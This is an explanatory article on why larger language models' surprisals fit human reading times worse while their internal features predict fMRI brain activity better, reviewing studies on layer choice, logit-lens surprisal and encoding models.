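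## Why can one model look more human by one measure and less human by another?

As the OPT models grow from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, their features predict brain activity better while their surprisals fit reading times worse. The brain test uses thousands of features from inside the model, while the reading test uses a single number per word from its output. Most studies change both the human data and the model measure at once, so they can't show which one matters.

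Researchers can test two explanations for the conflict by using surprisal to predict brain recordings and the model's features to predict reading times. If brain activity and reading behaviour resemble different kinds of model, surprisal should predict brain recordings better as models grow. If the conflict comes from what researchers take out of the model, surprisal should predict brain recordings worse as models grow, and features should predict reading times better.

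### One number against thousands

A model's last layer produces a list of features *h* for the text so far, and a fixed matrix *W* turns that list into a probability for every possible next word. Surprisal comes from those probabilities:

$$S(w_t) = -\log_2\, \text{softmax}(W h_{t-1})_{w_t}$$

An encoding model skips *W* and fits its own weights *b* for each voxel *v*:

$$\hat{y}_{v,t} = b_v \cdot h_t$$

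Training fixes *W* before the reading-time regression is fitted, so that regression can only rescale the surprisals, whereas the encoding model can fit thousands of weights for each voxel.

An invented example shows how this can produce opposite trends. Suppose the context doesn't help readers predict three words, which have surprisals of 4, 8 and 10 bits for them. A small model assigns the same surprisals. For a larger model, the context lowers the surprisal of the second word by 2 bits and that of the third, a name the model has memorised, by 9 bits, so its surprisals are 4, 6 and 1. The word that is hardest for readers is then the easiest for the larger model, and no slope applied to its surprisals can put the three words in the readers' order.

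But suppose the larger model has one feature for a word's rarity and another for how much the context helped predict it. An encoding model can put all its weight on the rarity feature and perfectly predict a voxel that responds as the readers do. More training on names would make the larger model's surprisals fit even worse but leave the encoding model's predictions unchanged.

The two formulas also differ in their subscripts, because surprisal depends on the model's state before it reads the word, whereas the features usually come from its state afterwards. The features therefore carry information about the word itself, such as its meaning and how common it is, whether or not the model predicted it.

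### Surprisal and brain recordings

Yi-Chien Lin and William Schuler, in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, used surprisal from 17 GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT models, with up to 66 billion parameters, to predict fMRI recordings of people listening to the Natural Stories texts. They spread each word's surprisal over the following seconds to match the slow blood response, then scored their regressions on held-out 30-second stretches. The fit got significantly worse as the models got larger (p < 0.01). An earlier test on the same recordings, with fewer models, had found no trend.

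Lin and Schuler found the same decline in the passage dataset (p < 0.05), but this result is weaker. They paired the brain response to each sentence with the surprisal of its last word, which measures how predictable that word was and depends little on how predictable the rest of the sentence was. When they averaged the responses over people, the decline remained significant for the stories but not for the passages. Their baselines also left out word frequency, which small models' surprisals follow more closely than large models' do. This could account for some of the small models' advantage.

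The trend on the same recordings changes when researchers use models' features instead of their surprisals. In Lin and colleagues' study of 25 models, larger models' features did better on the passages and on the Natural Stories and Provo reading times, while size made no significant difference for the stories. Surprisals from larger models do worse on all four datasets. So the trend depends more on whether researchers use features or surprisals than on whether they compare the model with brains or with behaviour.

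The rise with features isn't a sign of more human-like processing, since untrained models showed it too. Lin and colleagues suggest that very large untrained networks could replace expensively trained ones in this kind of work, but their training and test data may have overlapped, which weakens the case.

### Features and eye movements

Features gave the opposite result in *Eyettention II* (Deng, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small neural network to predict where a reader will look next and for how long. The network receives the reader's previous eye movements and features of the sentence from the last layer of a language model. Deng and colleagues tested models from the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families and one LLaMA 2 model, with between 110 million and 7 billion parameters. Within each family tested at more than one size, smaller models gave better predictions. The 110-million-parameter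 versions of BERT and RoBERTa did best of all.

Deng and colleagues tested these predictions on sentences and readers that the network had never seen, so a large set of features couldn't help it by identifying words whose average reading times it had already learned. This may be why they didn't find the rise with size that Lin and colleagues found for reading times.

The result is limited evidence about the effect of model size. The last layer is a poor choice for large models, whose best match with the brain often comes in much earlier layers. Deng and colleagues also kept most of the network's settings from an earlier version and used the smallest BERT and RoBERTa for their main experiments, so those settings may suit small models better. The language model also had little room to improve the timing predictions. For English, the network's predictions of how long the eyes would stay in one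 place were off by 65 milliseconds on average, compared with 68 for a baseline that always predicted the average.

The trend with size also depends on which part of the model researchers use. Gao and colleagues found that larger LLaMA models matched readers' backward eye movements better, but they used attention weights instead of features.

Having thousands of features isn't always an advantage, either. In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) predicted reading times from the surprisal of mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, and from the 2,048 features in each of its layers. They used the Provo corpus and five languages of the MECO recordings, and measured how much each predictor reduced the squared error of a baseline. The table shows the results for Provo, with the best layer in each case.

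| Reading measure (Provo) | Reduction in error with surprisal | Reduction in error with features |
|---|---|---|
| First fixation | 2.3 | 17.9 |
| Gaze duration | 40.0 | 57.2 |
| Total reading time | 290.6 | 198.1 |

For all three measures, the most predictive features came from the second of the model's 24 layers, which probably represents mostly the word itself. These features predicted gaze duration better than surprisal did in both English datasets, but surprisal did better in Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish. For total reading time, surprisal did better in four of the six datasets.

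The features did worse in these comparisons even though Tsipidi and colleagues reported results from the best of 24 layers, which favours the features. The features probably did worse because each MECO text collection has only about 2,000 words, too few to fit 2,048 weights well. The study didn't compare models of different sizes in a way that would reveal a trend.

### Predictions from the middle of a model

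Brain studies usually use whichever layer of a model best matches the brain data, while reading studies use the model's final output. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) argue that this difference explains the conflicting results. They calculated surprisal from every layer of GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models with 14 million to 66 billion parameters.

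They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step directly to the features from an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a probability for every word, and so a surprisal. They also used the tuned lens, because intermediate layers may represent words in a different format from the last layer. The tuned lens adds a conversion for each layer, trained to match the model's final predictions without using human data.

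The human data included self-paced reading, gaze durations, the Maze task and the N400. In the Maze task, a reader sees two words at a time and picks the one that continues the sentence. The N400 is a change in the brain's electrical activity that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. The table shows how much logit-lens surprisal improved the fit for two experiments in which people read the same stories. The figures are averaged over the models and multiplied by 1,000.

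| Natural Stories | First fifth of layers | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-paced reading | 23.6 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
| Maze task | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 31.8 |

Across all the datasets, Kuribayashi and colleagues found that gaze durations and self-paced reading times tended to match earlier layers of the network, while Maze times and the N400 tended to match later ones. The division is therefore between fast and slow responses, not between behaviour and brain activity, since Maze times are also behavioural. The researchers couldn't confirm the pattern for less common measures, such as the time readers spend on a word when they return to it.

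When Kuribayashi and colleagues used each model's best layer instead of its last, larger models fit the human data at least as well as smaller ones. The exception in English was the Maze task on Natural Stories, where larger models still did worse. In a separate test of five multilingual models on 13 languages, larger models still did worse in several.

The models had between 6 and 64 layers, so picking each model's best layer favours the larger models, which tend to have more layers to choose from. But a few layers that fit well by chance can't explain the whole result. In models with over a billion parameters, typically about 80% of the layers fit human behaviour better than the best-fitting final layer of any model in the same family. With the tuned lens, the share was lower, and in several cases under half.

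Later studies chose the layer on data separate from the test data. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (Hayakawa and Saggion, 2026) used 12 newer base models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, and eye-tracking data from people reading 12 short texts in English as a second language. Hayakawa and Saggion picked a layer using 11 of the texts and tested it on the twelfth. The chosen layer generally predicted gaze durations better than the last layer, but the improvements were small.

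*The Depth of a Prediction* tested whether the way a prediction develops across layers also matters. Riccio and Maturo measured how late in the network each word's surprisal settled, and found that people read late-settling words more slowly than other words with the same final surprisal. This held on unseen text even when the regression already included the best single layer. The improvement in predicting reading times was only about 2% as large as the improvement from surprisal itself, and it varied a lot between reading corpora.

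So large models do contain human-like predictions, but the early layers that fit fast reading behaviour produce surprisals much like those of a bigram model, as Kuribayashi and colleagues also showed. Later layers come closer to the predictions of the strongest model they tested. A large model's early predictions may fit reading times simply because it hasn't yet used much of the context. This explanation agrees with Michaelov and Levy's proposal that first-pass reading depends mostly on simple word statistics. It also means that the large model isn't predicting in a more human way than a small one, since its later layers replace the predictions that fit.

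The table below shows how each combination of measures changes as models grow.

| Taken from the model | Compared with | Trend as models get larger | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal, last layer | Reading times | Worse, for heavily trained models | Oh and Schuler |
| Surprisal, last layer | fMRI | Worse | *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* |
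| Surprisal, best layer | Reading times, Maze, N400 | Level or better, with exceptions | Kuribayashi and colleagues |
| Features, last layer | Reading times | Better on two of three datasets | Lin and colleagues |
| Features, last layer | Where the eyes go next, and for how long | Worse | Deng and colleagues |
| Features, best layer | fMRI | Better, then level from 3 to 30 billion parameters | Oota and colleagues; Antonello and colleagues |

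### Which layers match the brain, and why

If researchers knew what makes a layer match the brain, they could judge whether a larger model has more of it. A layer might match because it predicts the next word well, or because it compresses the text to its essentials. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, tested both explanations with the English, Chinese and French fMRI recordings of *The Little Prince*.

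Yang and colleagues used a 12-layer multilingual BERT to predict activity in 416 brain regions, and tested each regression on a whole scanner run that they had not used to fit it. For each layer, they calculated the average surprisal and the intrinsic dimensionality, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the features vary. A low dimensionality means the layer has compressed the text.

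Neither measure followed the brain scores in any of the three languages. Surprisal fell from layer to layer, with a sharp drop at the last, and intrinsic dimensionality peaked at layer 10. The paper's discussion of this result places the best brain scores in the middle layers. The paper also calls the curve U-shaped, which would put the best scores at the first and last layers, but the mismatch holds either way.

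However, most pairs of layers did not differ significantly in most brain regions, so a weak link with surprisal or compression would have been hard to detect. The model also received only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, which limits what its later layers could add. And results from a single small model can't show whether the same measures would explain the differences between small and large ones.

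Yang and colleagues think brain scores mostly reflect word meanings, which persist from layer to layer while the other features change. Word vectors that ignore context predicted brain activity at least as well as BERT did, which supports this idea. Context still contributed something, since BERT's last layer explained activity that its input layer did not in 46 of the 416 regions, while the input layer explained nothing extra in any region. Yang and colleagues suggest that context might matter more for a text with a more complex story and grammar than *The Little Prince*.

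### What each measure can show about shared processing

Researchers use surprisal to test a narrow claim, that people have trouble with a word in proportion to how unlikely it is according to the model. When a larger model's surprisals fit reading times worse, its predictions have probably moved away from readers' expectations. A good fit is weaker evidence of how people form those expectations, because counts of word pairs also fit reading times well.

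A brain score shows that a model's features contain information that varies with brain activity, but the model and the brain may obtain or use that information differently. The encoding model can ignore whatever the language model knows that doesn't help predict brain activity, so a larger model can have a higher brain score and still fit reading times less well. The larger model may represent more of what people represent and also predict words in ways that people can't.

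Surprisal from intermediate layers can show that a model computes something like readers' expectations on the way to its answer. To use this as evidence that a model is human-like, researchers would need a reason to choose a layer before seeing the human data. Kuribayashi and colleagues list finding the best layer automatically as an open question, and the best layer may depend on the reader. In 10 of the 12 models that Hayakawa and Saggion tested, surprisal's power to predict gaze durations lay slightly deeper in the network for people with small English vocabularies than for those with large ones. This may be because less skilled readers rely more on context to recognise a word, and deeper layers use more context.
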